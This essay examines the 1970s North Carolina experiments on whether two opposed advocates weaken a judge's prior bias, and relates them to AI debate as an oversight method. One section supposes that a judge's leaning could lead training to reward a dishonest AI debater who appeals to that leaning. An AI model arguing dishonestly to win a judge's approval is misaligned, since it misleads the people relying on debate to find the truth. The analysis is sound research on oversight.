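# Adversarial presentation and decision-maker bias: the experiments and their bearing on AI debate

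## Adversarial trials, AI debate and the problem of early judgment

Legal systems differ in who brings out the facts of a case. In the adversarial procedure used in England and the United States, a lawyer for each side argues that side's case to the judge or jury. In the inquisitorial procedure used in most of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning.

Defenders of the adversarial trial claim, among other things, that a judge who hears a case from two opposed advocates is less likely to settle on an answer early and interpret everything afterwards to fit it. In the early 1970s, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind of the University of North Carolina tested a version of this claim in the laboratory. They gave some judges a leaning before the case began, and the form of presentation made a significant difference to the verdicts of those judges but not of the others.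 AI safety researchers have since proposed letting two AI systems argue for opposed answers in front of a human or a weaker model, who picks the winner. The same question arises there because that judge may also start with a view.

### How the two trials run

Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), compared the two ways of examining a witness. The example is a manslaughter charge after reckless driving, in which a pedestrian saw the accident. The court must establish how fast the car was going, what the traffic signals showed and who was driving.

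In an adversarial trial, the pedestrian is one side's witness. If the prosecution calls her, she has probably told her story in a lawyer's office before she answers that lawyer's fairly narrow questions in court. The defence lawyer then cross-examines her, either to make her look unreliable or to get something useful to the defence. Defence witnesses go through the same process with the sides reversed. Jurors mostly listen. The judge can ask a question that badly needs asking, but a higher court may overturn the judgment if the judge does this too much. A judge who knows nothing about the case beforehand will also struggle to ask anything useful.

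In a continental trial, the prosecution and the defence have no witnesses of their own. The judge asks the pedestrian to tell the court what she knows, interrupting only to clear up a point or bring her back to the subject. The judge then questions her, partly about her reliability. The parties may add questions afterwards, but by then little remains to ask. A lawyer who rehearsed her testimony with her would come close to committing a crime.

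Nobody can question a witness properly without some idea of what the witness might know. So the continental judge typically gets a file before the trial, the dossier, with summaries of what the potential witnesses can say. In theory a magistrate closely supervises the making of this file. In practice the police compile most of it, according to Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), who draws on a study of France, Italy and Germany. (Freedman was a committed defender of the American system, and his picture of Europe is not a flattering one.)

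Real trials are less tidy than these two sketches. Continental lawyers make one-sided closing speeches too, and the defence speaks last. Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure of 1877 allowed the parties to cross-examine, but German lawyers did not use the provision at the time Damaska wrote, while in Spain and Scandinavia the parties did examine witnesses. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review* (1977), an assessment of Thibaut and Walker's work, called the European system basically adversarial. Prosecutor and defence counsel oppose each other there as well, and it is mainly the lawyers who suggest what evidence the court should hear. On their account, the systems differ chiefly in how much of the questioning the judge does. The 1972 experiment left out the questioning judge, the most distinctive figure in the continental courtroom, and reduced the inquisitorial trial to one neutral person reading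 out both sides' facts.

### Fuller's argument

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of why the procedure should affect the judge's thinking. He argued, roughly, that a judge who has to investigate cannot treat all testimony as equally important, and needs an early theory of what the case is about to tell what is relevant. Before long the evidence seems to fit a familiar pattern, and the judge gives the case the label that usually goes with it. The label is provisional at first, but it leaves a strong impression, and the judge gives less attention to evidence against it than to evidence for it. In the driving case, a judge who has read the file as a story about a drunk driver will ask the pedestrian whether the car was swerving, and may never ask about the traffic lights.

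Fuller thought that even a diligent, fair-minded judge could settle on a view too early, out of an understandable wish to bring order to the hearing. He therefore doubted that good intentions would prevent it. His remedy was a pair of opposing advocates, each with an interest in a different reading of the case. While both press their readings, the case stays open, and the judge has time to notice what is peculiar about it. The lawyers also do the questioning, so the judge does not need a theory of the case to guide it.

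Damaska described the investigating judge in similar terms but was much less sure of the remedy. Knowing the file beforehand leads the judge to form tentative hypotheses, which influence both the questions the judge asks and how receptive the judge is to the answers. Judges usually know about this danger, and Damaska thought their awareness reduced it but didn't remove it. Damaska also admitted that little of this rested on experiment and that much of it was intuition, even among experimental psychologists.

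Freedman quotes Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana and wrote that a person who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request cannot help being partial. This supports Fuller less than it seems to, because a file that comes entirely from one side would bias its reader even if Fuller were wrong about how early theories harden.

Fuller's passage ends with the phrase that the experimenters later took up. He writes that only adversary presentation seems able to check people's inborn habit of judging "too swiftly in terms of the familiar that which is not yet fully known". The phrase first appeared in a 1958 report on lawyers' professional responsibility, which Fuller wrote with John Randall for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. It appeared again in "The Adversary System",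 Fuller's chapter in *Talks on American Law*, a collection first published in 1961. Diamond and Zeisel cite the chapter when they credit Fuller with the general argument. Freedman cites both but describes the report as adopting a thesis of Fuller's, which makes the chapter sound like the original. In the 1958 report, the legal profession was setting out its own duties and had partisan advocacy to justify, and no data supported the claim.

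An experimenter could test at least three separate claims in the argument:

1. Judges form a leaning before they have heard the whole case.
2. The leaning distorts how they read the evidence that comes afterwards.
3. Separate, opposed advocates reduce that distortion.

These don't necessarily go together. Judges might form early leanings but drop them easily, leaving the advocates nothing to correct. Or a leaning might distort the judge's reading while the advocates do nothing about it, or even make it worse because one of them argues skillfully for what the judge already believes.

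Thibaut and his colleagues studied the effect of advocates by planting a leaning in the decision-maker, which let them skip the question of how leanings arise. This shortcut is sensible, but it differs somewhat from Fuller's account, in which the judge forms the leaning from the evidence during the hearing. Damaska, citing Jeremy Bentham, identified a separate danger, that a judge may expect guilt before learning anything about the case. In the experiments, "decision-maker bias" means a leaning towards one verdict that, like this expectation, exists before the case begins.

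With a planted leaning, the claim about advocates becomes a prediction about four groups of judges. Let B₁ and U₁ be the shares of guilty verdicts among biased and unbiased judges who heard one neutral presenter, and B₂ and U₂ the corresponding shares among judges who heard two advocates. If the planted leaning is towards guilt, Fuller's argument predicts that

B₁ − U₁ > B₂ − U₂.

The bias should move verdicts less when two advocates present the case. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor (bias) depends on another (form of presentation). If advocates lowered the number of guilty verdicts by the same amount among all judges, the prediction would fail, because the bias would have the same effect under both forms of presentation.

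Even a clear interaction would not show which part of Fuller's remedy helps, because the remedy both relieves the judge of running the inquiry and has two partisans argue the case. If the problem comes from running the inquiry, a judge who only listened to one neutral speaker might do just as well. Freedman distinguishes Fuller's claim from another that often accompanies it, that partisan lawyers have more reason to look for evidence. This second claim concerns the evidence that reaches the judge, and it could hold even if advocates did nothing to keep the judge open-minded.

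### The research programme and its two strands

Thibaut was a psychologist and Walker a law professor; Lind was their graduate student. The US National Science Foundation funded their project, "Human Behavior and the Legal Process". In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) reasoned that the public expects both courts and scientists to use procedures that combat bias, so researchers should be able to vary one part of the judicial process at a time, in a controlled setting, and measure what changes. The first study examined the judge's bias. The next, by Walker, Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli, varied the order in which the sides spoke, and the 1973 study examined what lawyers do with the facts they find. Thibaut and Walker collected the work in *Procedural Justice* (1975).

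The book contains two kinds of research that are easy to confuse. One measures how a procedure affects decisions, such as the verdict the judge reaches or the facts that reach the judge. The other examines which procedure people find fair or would choose for themselves, and here the adversarial trial did very well. Diamond and Zeisel report that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it to the alternatives offered, and Lind and others published a cross-national study of such preferences in 1978. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that people who lived under a different system preferred this one.

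Ratings of fairness are still not evidence about bias. A person who rates a trial as fair has seen only one hearing and one verdict, and can't know what the same judge would have decided without the bias or after a different presentation. People may also like a procedure for reasons unrelated to the judge's bias, so a procedure could satisfy every litigant without reducing that bias. In one of the book's experiments, participants' satisfaction rose by equal amounts when the trial had two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on the client's side, and when the client had chosen the lawyer. Who chose the lawyer probably doesn't affect how a judge weighs testimony.

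### AI debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to answer unaided. Two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case, though later researchers have often used a weaker AI model as the judge. Training rewards the winner, which reinforces the behaviour that won. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best way to win is to argue honestly for the true answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it before deciding.

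AI debate relies on the judge's verdict tracking the arguments. Suppose, hypothetically, that on a yes-or-no question the judge follows a prior leaning in half of all debates and decides the other half on the arguments, and that the honest debater wins 80% of the debates decided on the arguments. When the leaning is correct, the honest debater wins 90% of all debates (the 50% decided by the leaning, plus 40% decided on the arguments). When it is wrong, the honest debater wins only the 40%. Training would then reward the dishonest debater more often than the honest one on the questions where the judge most needs correcting. At the same 80% rate, the judge would have to follow the leaning in fewer than 37.5% of debates for the honest debater to win more often than not on these questions. A debater that could guess the leaning would also have good reason to appeal to it.

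If opposed advocates weaken the pull of a prior leaning, as Fuller's argument implies, debate would partly correct for a judge's early leaning. The legal experiments bear on this only indirectly, partly because they used a different baseline. Thibaut and his colleagues compared two advocates with a neutral speaker who gave both sides' facts. Consultancy, the baseline for AI debate, uses a single partisan, who may be arguing for the wrong answer and has no reason to mention the facts against it. Debate could therefore beat consultancy just because the judge hears the other side, without weakening anyone's prior leaning.

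## The 1972 experiment and its repetition abroad

Thibaut, Walker and Lind published their bias experiment in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1972 as "Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking". They defined bias with Fuller's phrase about judging too swiftly, but as Damaska noted, they gave their judges a narrower bias, an expectation that the defendant was guilty.

### The tavern fight

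The case was about a tavern fight. One man attacked another, who responded with force and later faced criminal charges for it. The student judges had to decide whether he had stayed within the limits of lawful self-defence.

Lind and colleagues used a very similar case the following year and summarized it more fully. Adams and Zemp had been close friends for years and had started gambling heavily together. They met at a tavern to discuss their complicated dealings. Zemp eventually knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

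The 1972 judges learned two legal standards for such a case. Under the subjective standard, a man who repels an attack may not use more force than he himself thinks necessary. Under the objective standard, he may not use more than a reasonable person would think necessary in the same circumstances. If Adams panicked and sincerely believed that only the glass would save him, he passes the subjective standard but may well fail the objective one. Damaska saw that this difference could cause trouble but thought it probably mattered little, since people in simulated trials are less reluctant to convict than real courts are. That readiness to convict is itself a reason for some caution, since a student's verdict cannot send anyone to prison.

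The judges learned the details of the fight from fifty short statements of fact. Half of them suggested that the force was justified and half that it wasn't. The experimenters had sorted the statements with a scaling technique rather than by their own impression of what sounded damaging. In the 1973 study, eight law students rated the statements using a method devised by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each student placed every statement in one of a series of categories that seemed evenly spaced to them, from very favourable to one man to very favourable to the other. The typical placement became the statement's score.

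Every judge heard the same fifty facts, so differences between groups had to come from the planted bias, the form of presentation, the order of the two sides or chance. The facts were also evenly split between guilt and innocence, which is when a bias is most likely to affect the verdict. If forty facts had pointed to guilt and ten to innocence, most judges would have convicted with or without a bias, leaving little for the presenters to correct. The experiment may therefore show close to the largest effect that presentation can have, and ordinary cases, many of them lopsided, would probably show a smaller one.

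### Planting the bias

The judges were college students. Before the trial, the experimenters read half of them a series of other cases involving the same kind of act, and in most of those cases the act had been unlawful. Diamond and Zeisel called the experiment a clever way to study pre-trial bias. It matches Fuller's worry quite well, because the earlier cases supply a familiar pattern and the experiment tests whether the judge makes the new case fit it. Bentham thought that real judges come to expect guilt in much the same way, by seeing criminals all day.

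The bias was mild, though. The students picked it up shortly before the trial from a few cases about strangers. Someone who has believed for twenty years that men who fight in bars deserve what they get might be harder to move, and the experiment provides no evidence about such people.

The bias also ran only towards guilt, since no group of judges heard a series of cases in which the act was mostly lawful. The result therefore doesn't show whether separate presenters weaken leanings in general or only an expectation of guilt. Students might be wary of a prosecutor but not of defence counsel, in which case the procedure would do less to weaken a judge's leaning towards acquittal.

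One could also object that the "biased" judges had only learned a base rate. If most acts of this kind are unlawful, expecting this one to be unlawful is not obviously a mistake. The experimenters had no independently correct verdict to compare the judges' decisions with, so they could measure only how far the judges followed the expectation.

### One presenter or two

In the adversarial version, two students sat at separate tables with signs reading "prosecution" and "defense". The prosecutor read out the 25 damaging facts and the defence counsel read the 25 favourable ones. In the nonadversarial version, one person read all 50, still in two blocks. In both versions, the judges sat in panels and only listened.

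The experimenters also varied which block came first. Two levels of bias, two forms of presentation and two orders made eight combinations. The students gave one judgment after hearing the first block and another after hearing both.

The two versions differed only in how many people read the sentences to the judges and what the signs on the tables said. The judges heard the same sentences, grouped in the same way. The prosecutor didn't choose which facts to use or argue about what they meant, and neither side could attack the other's facts. This helps the experiment, because a brilliant closing speech can't explain a difference in verdicts, but it also means that the "advocates" did almost nothing that advocates do. Damaska thought the procedure looked more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence, though closing arguments also include some argument about the facts.

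### The verdicts

Diamond and Zeisel list three findings. Judges with the planted bias gave more guilty verdicts overall. The side the judges heard last influenced them more, which psychologists call a recency effect. The bias had a greater effect on judges who heard one presenter than on judges who heard two.

This last finding is the interaction that Fuller's argument predicts, and the experimenters themselves seem to have thought it the most important result in their book. Damaska broke it down by type of judge:

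- Among unbiased judges, the form of presentation made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts.
- Among biased judges, those who heard one presenter gave significantly more guilty verdicts than those who heard two.
- The gap among biased judges was widest midway, when the single presenter had read out only the damaging facts.

Neither Damaska nor Diamond and Zeisel report the number of judges, the share of guilty verdicts in each group or the test values. The figures in this table are invented to make the arithmetic of the interaction easier to follow.

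| Invented share of guilty verdicts | One presenter | Two presenters |
|---|---|---|
| Biased judges | 70% | 55% |
| Unbiased judges | 45% | 45% |
| Effect of the bias | 25 points | 10 points |

With one presenter the bias adds 25 percentage points to the share of guilty verdicts, and with two presenters it adds 10. The interaction is the difference between these differences, 15 points. Reading across the rows gives the same number. Moving from one presenter to two lowers guilty verdicts by 15 points among biased judges and by nothing among unbiased judges, and 15 minus 0 is again 15. In the notation used earlier,

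(B₁ − U₁) − (B₂ − U₂) = (B₁ − B₂) − (U₁ − U₂).

Damaska's version of the result, a significant difference in one group and none in the other, is weaker evidence for an interaction than it sounds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two presenters lowered guilty verdicts by 15 points among biased judges and by 5 points among unbiased judges, and that each estimate had a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 7 points. The 15-point drop is significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The 5-point drop is far from significant. But the two drops differ by only 10 points, with a standard error of about 10, and chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly a third of the time. A researcher could therefore truthfully report a significant effect among biased judges and no significant effect among unbiased judges,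 yet have no good evidence that the two groups differed.

Diamond and Zeisel report the relevant comparison, between the effects of the bias under the two procedures, so the claim doesn't rest on Damaska's contrast alone.

If the null result for unbiased judges is right, a court that switched to two presenters would change verdicts only among judges who were already biased. In the invented table, the switch would lower guilty verdicts by 15 points among judges with the planted bias, or by 3 points overall if one judge in five had that bias.

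### The gap at the halfway point

Midway through the experiment, the biased judges in both versions had heard the same 25 damaging facts and nothing in the defendant's favour. In one version, a student behind a "prosecution" sign had read out the facts. In the other, a student who spoke for neither side had read them. Surprisingly, the judges who had listened to the neutral student were more inclined to find the defendant guilty than those who had listened to the prosecution.

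The gap was widest before the defence had spoken, so the defence's arguments can't be what was protecting the judges at that point. In Fuller's account, advocates keep a case open by pressing rival readings of it, but these judges had heard only one advocate, with the other waiting at the next table.

The midway gap could be partly due to the order of the facts, which the experimenters kept in two blocks so that the two versions would be comparable. A neutral investigator's report would normally mix facts for and against the defendant. Judges who trusted a speaker's claim to be neutral, and then heard 25 facts in a row against the defendant, might reasonably have concluded halfway through that the case was going badly for him.

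Courts also reach a verdict only after hearing all the evidence, so the judgment after all fifty facts is the one that matters for the defendant. Damaska doesn't say how much of the gap remained by then, or whether the remaining gap was significant by itself. Asking for an early judgment may have changed the final one, since people sometimes stick to an answer they have committed to. That could have happened under either procedure, but it would matter more where the early answers were more extreme.

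### How much weight the result can bear

In 1973, Lind and colleagues told their law-review readers that a difference is significant if chance alone would produce it less than five times in a hundred. They advised readers to regard only the differences reported as significant as real. This is reasonable protection against reading too much into noise, but it can lead readers to treat a non-significant difference as proof that there was no effect.

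How serious that mistake would be depends on the number of judges. The 1973 study, by the same three researchers, had 104 law students in twelve conditions, eight to ten in each. Suppose the 1972 experiment had groups of about the same size, with ten judges in each of its eight combinations. Pooling the two orders would leave twenty judges in each cell of the table above. If the judges gave simple verdicts of guilty or not guilty, and having two presenters changed the rate of guilty verdicts among unbiased judges by 15 percentage points, an experiment of that size would detect the change only about one time in six, so finding no significant difference among those judges would not rule out a fairly large one.

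Interactions are harder still to detect, because they combine the noise of four groups. With twenty judges per cell, an interaction in guilty verdicts would have to exceed 40 percentage points to reach significance. An experimenter would need roughly 1,300 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point interaction in the invented table. With a graded measure, such as how sure each judge was of the defendant's guilt, the experimenter would need fewer judges, because it records more than a yes or no.

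The experimenters found a significant interaction even though their groups were small, so the effect they observed must have been large. But large estimates from small experiments tend to be too high. When a modest effect is tested on small groups, only samples that happen to exaggerate it reach significance, and a later, larger study usually finds a smaller effect.

The panels raise a related problem. If several judges heard the same reading together, a prosecutor who mumbled or an unusually likeable defence counsel would have affected all of them. Ten judges in two panels would then provide less statistical information than ten who each heard a separate reading.

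However, the experimenters set out to test whether adversarial presentation counteracts a judge's bias, and the interaction they found was in the direction Fuller's argument implied. It is therefore less likely to be due to chance than if they had found it by searching the data for something to report. This reasoning gives less support to the midway finding, which concerns one kind of judge at one moment. With three factors and repeated measurements, there are many such comparisons in which a gap could appear by chance.

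The early critics didn't dispute the experiment's results. Damaska conceded that the findings were valid but disputed their interpretation. Peter Brett, whose 1973 critique Freedman discusses, was most concerned with an inquisitorial judge's freedom to look for material that neither party wants to present. Diamond and Zeisel objected mainly that the two versions differed more than real courts do. They also doubted that college students could stand in for the wider public, and asked for replications with more representative participants.

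The 1972 experiment gives limited support to Fuller. Its results make it more likely than not that the form of presentation can change how much a newly formed expectation of guilt affects the verdict, at least when American students judge an evenly balanced case. They are a poor basis for estimating the size of the change.

### The repetition abroad

The experiment was worth repeating in other countries because its result might have depended more on American students' habits than on procedure. American students know what a prosecutor is for, and a sign reading "prosecution" may be enough to put them on guard. Students who grew up with judges who lead the questioning might trust a neutral presenter more than Americans do, which would widen the gap between the procedures. Or they might see a prosecutor as an impartial official, which would close it.

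Lind, Thibaut and Walker took up the question in a cross-cultural comparison, which the *Virginia Law Review* published in 1976. It is easy to confuse with other work from the same programme. Diamond and Zeisel wrote in 1977 that Thibaut and Walker had replicated their experiments in France, Germany and England, but this remark probably doesn't mean that the bias result was confirmed in those countries. Diamond and Zeisel introduced it by saying that culture may affect which procedures people prefer. When discussing individual experiments, they linked those countries to a study of preferences and mentioned no foreign judges for the bias experiment.

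Lind, Erickson and colleagues (1978) later published that study of preferences in full as *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*. They compared how people in four countries perceived four procedures for settling a dispute, ranging from inquisitorial to adversarial, with two kinds of investigator in between.

Another study from the programme also dealt with preferences and had larger national samples. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, recruited 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg. At each site, 96 students played disputants and 32 law students played decision-makers. The dispute was again between Zemp and Adams. The students judged how similar twelve procedures were, said which they preferred and rated their characteristics. LaTour and colleagues also worried about cultural familiarity, since people may be satisfied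 with a procedure partly because they are used to it. They thought the earlier comparisons had offered too few procedures, all of them familiar models.

The 1976 comparison is the only study abroad that addressed bias, since the others measured preferences, which are not evidence about bias. Contemporary accounts of the programme give little information about it. Diamond and Zeisel report neither its samples nor its results. LaTour and colleagues, who included Thibaut and Walker, cite only the 1972 article for the programme's work on bias. Neither account establishes which countries took part, how many judges there were or whether the interaction appeared outside the United States. The comparison also came from the same three researchers as the original experiment. Even if it clearly succeeded, something in how this team ran its trials, such as the way its presenters read out the facts, could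 have helped produce the result.

### Later replications

No other research group appears to have published a direct replication in the half-century since. MacCoun (1998), reviewing research on how bias affects the reading of evidence, found that exact replications were fairly rare in social science, partly because journal editors and reviewers were biased against publishing them. The lack of one therefore counts less against the experiment than it otherwise would. Most replications in social science are "conceptual", meaning that they test the same idea with different materials and methods. MacCoun thought this was probably healthy, since a result that survives a change of method is less likely to be a product of the method.

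The nearest thing to a conceptual replication in Thibaut and Walker's book is the experiment on speaking order. Diamond and Zeisel say that it further supported some of the bias experiment's conclusions. But it varied which side went first and whether each side's evidence ran from weak to strong or strong to weak. It is therefore better evidence about the recency effect than about whether two presenters weaken a planted bias.

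A direct replication would be fairly simple to design. It would need many more judges than the 1973 study had, a group leaning towards acquittal, and separate results for the midway and final judgments. It could also include a more realistic neutral presenter, who mixes the damaging and favourable facts, to see whether the gap remains. MacCoun points out that replication can't remove a bias built into a study's method. If presenting the facts in two blocks exaggerated the difference between the procedures in 1972, an exact copy would exaggerate it again, in any country and with any number of judges.

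## Why separate advocates and speaking order could change a verdict

In the 1972 experiment, adding a second reader and two signs on the tables weakened a planted expectation of guilt. The judges heard the same sentences in both versions, so the difference must have come from how they perceived the speakers. At least five explanations could account for this, and they differ on which judges an advocate would influence and when.

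### What a judge might make of an advocate

Diamond and Zeisel suggested that judges discount what advocates tell them because everyone expects an advocate to be one-sided, while a speaker who seems balanced gets less scrutiny. They linked this to attribution theory, the social psychology of how people infer the reasons for someone's behaviour. A judge who hears a damaging fact from a prosecutor can put it down partly to the prosecutor's job, but has no such reason to discount it when a neutral student reads it out. This fits the midway result, in which biased judges were readier to convict after hearing the neutral student. It fits the final verdicts less well, because by then the judges had a reason to discount both sides.

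*Ordering Proof* (Spottswood 2015), a law professor's study of how courts arrange evidence, reports that Thibaut and Walker had two explanations of their own. One was reactance, the tendency to resist open attempts at persuasion. Discounting makes a prosecutor's facts count for less, but reactance could make them count against the prosecution. Reactance should also grow with the pressure, and there was little pressure in the 1972 experiment, where a student read aloud behind a sign. If reactance produced the result, a real prosecutor who argues and insists should produce a larger one. Reactance doesn't explain by itself why the form of presentation mattered only to biased judges, since unbiased people dislike being pushed too.

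Their other explanation was that hearing two opposed sides made judges conscious of their own bias. This would explain the null result among unbiased judges, who had no bias to notice. It also suggests a simpler alternative to advocates, which is to warn a judge who hears a neutral presenter that the earlier cases may have influenced them. Spottswood cites a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which actively considering the opposite hypothesis reduced some forms of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Advocates are probably not the only way to get a judge to consider the opposite hypothesis.

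In Fuller's own account, a judge who can see defence counsel waiting at the next table knows that the case is still in dispute and that another version is coming. This explanation requires neither distrust nor self-awareness. A neutral reader who starts with 25 damaging facts gives no such signal. An experimenter could test the account by having the neutral reader announce at the start that 25 favourable facts will follow. If the midway gap closed, the judges had been responding to missing information rather than to the reader's neutrality.

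An opponent's case might also interrupt a judge who is still piecing together a story. In a real adversarial trial, cross-examination does this after every witness. The 1972 experiment was a poor test of this because both versions switched from one side's facts to the other's at the same point and differed only in who was speaking. The midway gap had already appeared by the time of the switch.

### When discounting makes bias worse

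A judge who distrusts partisans gives their evidence less weight. Whether this reduces the judge's prior bias depends on how the judge combines that bias with the evidence.

Suppose that the verdict is a weighted average on a scale from −1 (certainly innocent) to +1 (certainly guilty). The judge starts with a leaning towards guilt that has value +1 and weight 10. There are fifty facts, each with weight 1. Half have value +1 and half have value −1. The facts cancel out, but the leaning remains:

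(10 + 25 − 25) / (10 + 25 + 25) = 10/60 = 0.17.

If the leaning also distorts how the judge reads the facts, so that those pointing to guilt get weight 1.5, the verdict moves further towards guilt:

(10 + 37.5 − 25) / (10 + 37.5 + 25) = 22.5/72.5 = 0.31.

Now take a judge who reads the facts evenly but halves the weight of every one because it comes from a partisan:

(10 + 12.5 − 12.5) / (10 + 12.5 + 12.5) = 10/35 = 0.29.

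Discounting has moved this judge from 0.17 to 0.29, towards the verdict the judge favoured all along, because the judge discounted everything except that initial leaning. A judge who believed nobody in the courtroom would keep their initial belief.

A judge who both distorts and discounts does even worse. Halving the weights from 1.5 and 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 raises the verdict from 0.31 to 0.39. When a judge averages, discounting therefore helps only if the facts that agree with the judge's leaning lose a larger share of their weight than the opposing facts do. If the judge halves the weight of the opposing facts, the agreeing facts must lose more than 63% of theirs to bring the verdict below 0.31.

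A judge who expects guilt may already be sceptical of the defence's facts and largely uncritical of the prosecution's. A sign reading "prosecution" would then make the judge scrutinise the prosecution's facts more, while a sign reading "defense" would not make them any more sceptical of the defence's. But this is a more specific claim than saying that people distrust partisans.

The conclusion also depends on judges averaging the facts. Some judges might instead keep a running total, in which each fact adds to the case for guilt or subtracts from it. The table compares the two rules.

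| How the judge weighs the facts | Weighted average | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.17 | 10 |
| Agreeing facts at 1.5 | 0.31 | 22.5 |
| Evenly, then all halved | 0.29 | 10 |
| Agreeing facts at 1.5, then all halved | 0.39 | 16.25 |

With a running total, equal discounting helps only a judge who distorts the facts, because it halves the distortion along with everything else. This version matches the 1972 pattern fairly well. After 25 damaging facts, the distorting judge's total is 47.5 when a neutral reader presents the facts and 28.75 when a prosecutor does, a gap of 18.75. After all fifty facts, the gap shrinks to 6.25, compared with zero for an unbiased judge.

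Averaging can't produce the midway gap in this example, because at that point the leaning and every fact have value +1, so the average is 1 whatever their weights. The running total implies a midway gap of 12.5 among unbiased judges, which a replication could look for.

People don't seem to follow either rule consistently. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. They used these answers to calculate what each person should believe next under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Bayes' rule is a running total if belief is measured by the logarithm of the odds. When people judged the evidence piece by piece, their ratings did not differ significantly from the calculated ones at any single stage. When they judged a whole block of defence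 evidence after a block of prosecution evidence, they put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, against a calculated 63%. The 1972 judges also responded after whole blocks, so the running total may fit them less well than the arithmetic suggests.

### How a leaning grows during a case

The weight of 1.5 was an assumption, but psychologists have measured distortions of this kind. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo of Cornell University studied what they called predecisional distortion, jurors' tendency to interpret new evidence as supporting whichever side they currently favour. In the first of two experiments, 126 college students read background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*. Another 122 read similar material about a different case. Carlson and Russo found the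 distortion in both students and prospective jurors, according to the study's press release, Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001).

These leanings arose while people read the case, as in Fuller's account, without anyone planting them. Hope, Memon and McGeorge studied both kinds of leaning in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, measuring distortion in 116 students eligible for jury service, some of whom had seen publicity damaging to the defendant before the trial. Adding a comparison between one presenter and two to that design would show whether advocates reduce the distortion itself or only change the final verdict.

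The legal scholar Dan Simon and his colleagues reached a similar idea by a different method. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) describes "coherence-based reasoning", in which the facts shape the conclusion and the emerging conclusion also changes how people see the facts. In the experiments, participants first rated evidence in short, unrelated stories. They later rated nearly identical evidence as part of a complicated legal case, and their ratings had moved towards the verdict they gave. Spottswood notes that the participants did not realize this and tended to remember their first ratings as closer to the later ones than they had been.

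Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, used a version of one of Simon's cases, in which a company accuses an employee of stealing money from its safe. At the start, participants read, for example, that an eyewitness was 99% confident of having seen a particular person bring flowers for a colleague, and rated how far this showed that the person had brought them. After giving a verdict on the theft, they rated the eyewitness evidence against the employee. Their ratings shifted towards their own verdicts by an average of 0.42 points on an 11-point scale (about 4% of the scale) in the first experiment, with 221 participants, and by 0.57 points (about 5%) in the second, with 332. A shift of this size would hardly matter for one piece of evidence, but shifts across a dozen pieces could matter in a close case.

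Engel and colleagues took the second ratings after the verdict, so some of the shift could be people justifying a decision they had already made. Earlier work suggests that this is not the main cause. In a separate article, Simon and colleagues (2004) recount that in experiments by Holyoak and Simon, most of the change came before people committed to a decision. Spottswood adds that ratings shifted even when participants had postponed the decision or did not know they would be asked for a verdict.

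The Cultural Cognition Project blog post *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016) describes the process as a rolling confirmation bias. People treat the early evidence fairly evenly, and the distortion grows as they become more confident in one outcome. A planted bias would start the distortion earlier, because the judge would favour one outcome before hearing any facts. It might also make the 1972 procedure a stricter test of advocates than an ordinary trial, where they could try to keep decision-makers undecided before anyone favours an outcome.

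This research makes Fuller's diagnosis more plausible but provides little evidence that his remedy works. Participants didn't notice their own shifts, which suggests that good intentions aren't enough and that something outside the judge has to prompt a correction. But a partisan source may not prompt one. Marshall's (2015) master's thesis, *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, examined evidence presented as persuasion and found that people still distorted it. People can evidently distrust a speaker and still distort evidence in favour of the leading side, the combination that did worst under averaging in the example above.

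### Does the last speaker have an advantage?

If an early leaning distorts how people judge later evidence, the side that speaks first should benefit, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Such an effect was commonly expected before the North Carolina experiments, although Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, had already pointed out that it appeared only under certain conditions. Thibaut and his colleagues found the opposite, a recency effect, both in their bias experiment and in the experiment on speaking order that Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1972.

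The speaking-order experiment also varied where each side put its strongest facts, and Engel and colleagues count a significant recency effect in three of its four conditions. The effect was largest when the first side presented its facts from strongest to weakest and the second from weakest to strongest. Judges rated the defendant's conduct on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher numbers meant more clearly lawful. According to Spottswood, the average rating on the same facts in this arrangement was 6.77 when the defence spoke second and 3.5 when the prosecution did, a difference of more than a third of the scale.

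Thibaut and Walker thought that a judge in a legal setting avoids committing during the first side's case and becomes more receptive to the second. This complicates Fuller's remedy, which was to keep the judge from committing early. If advocates do this by signalling that another version is coming, they may give an advantage to the side that speaks second. The explanation also implies that the recency effect should be stronger with two advocates than with one neutral reader. The 1972 design was well suited to testing this because it varied both who presented the case and the speaking order.

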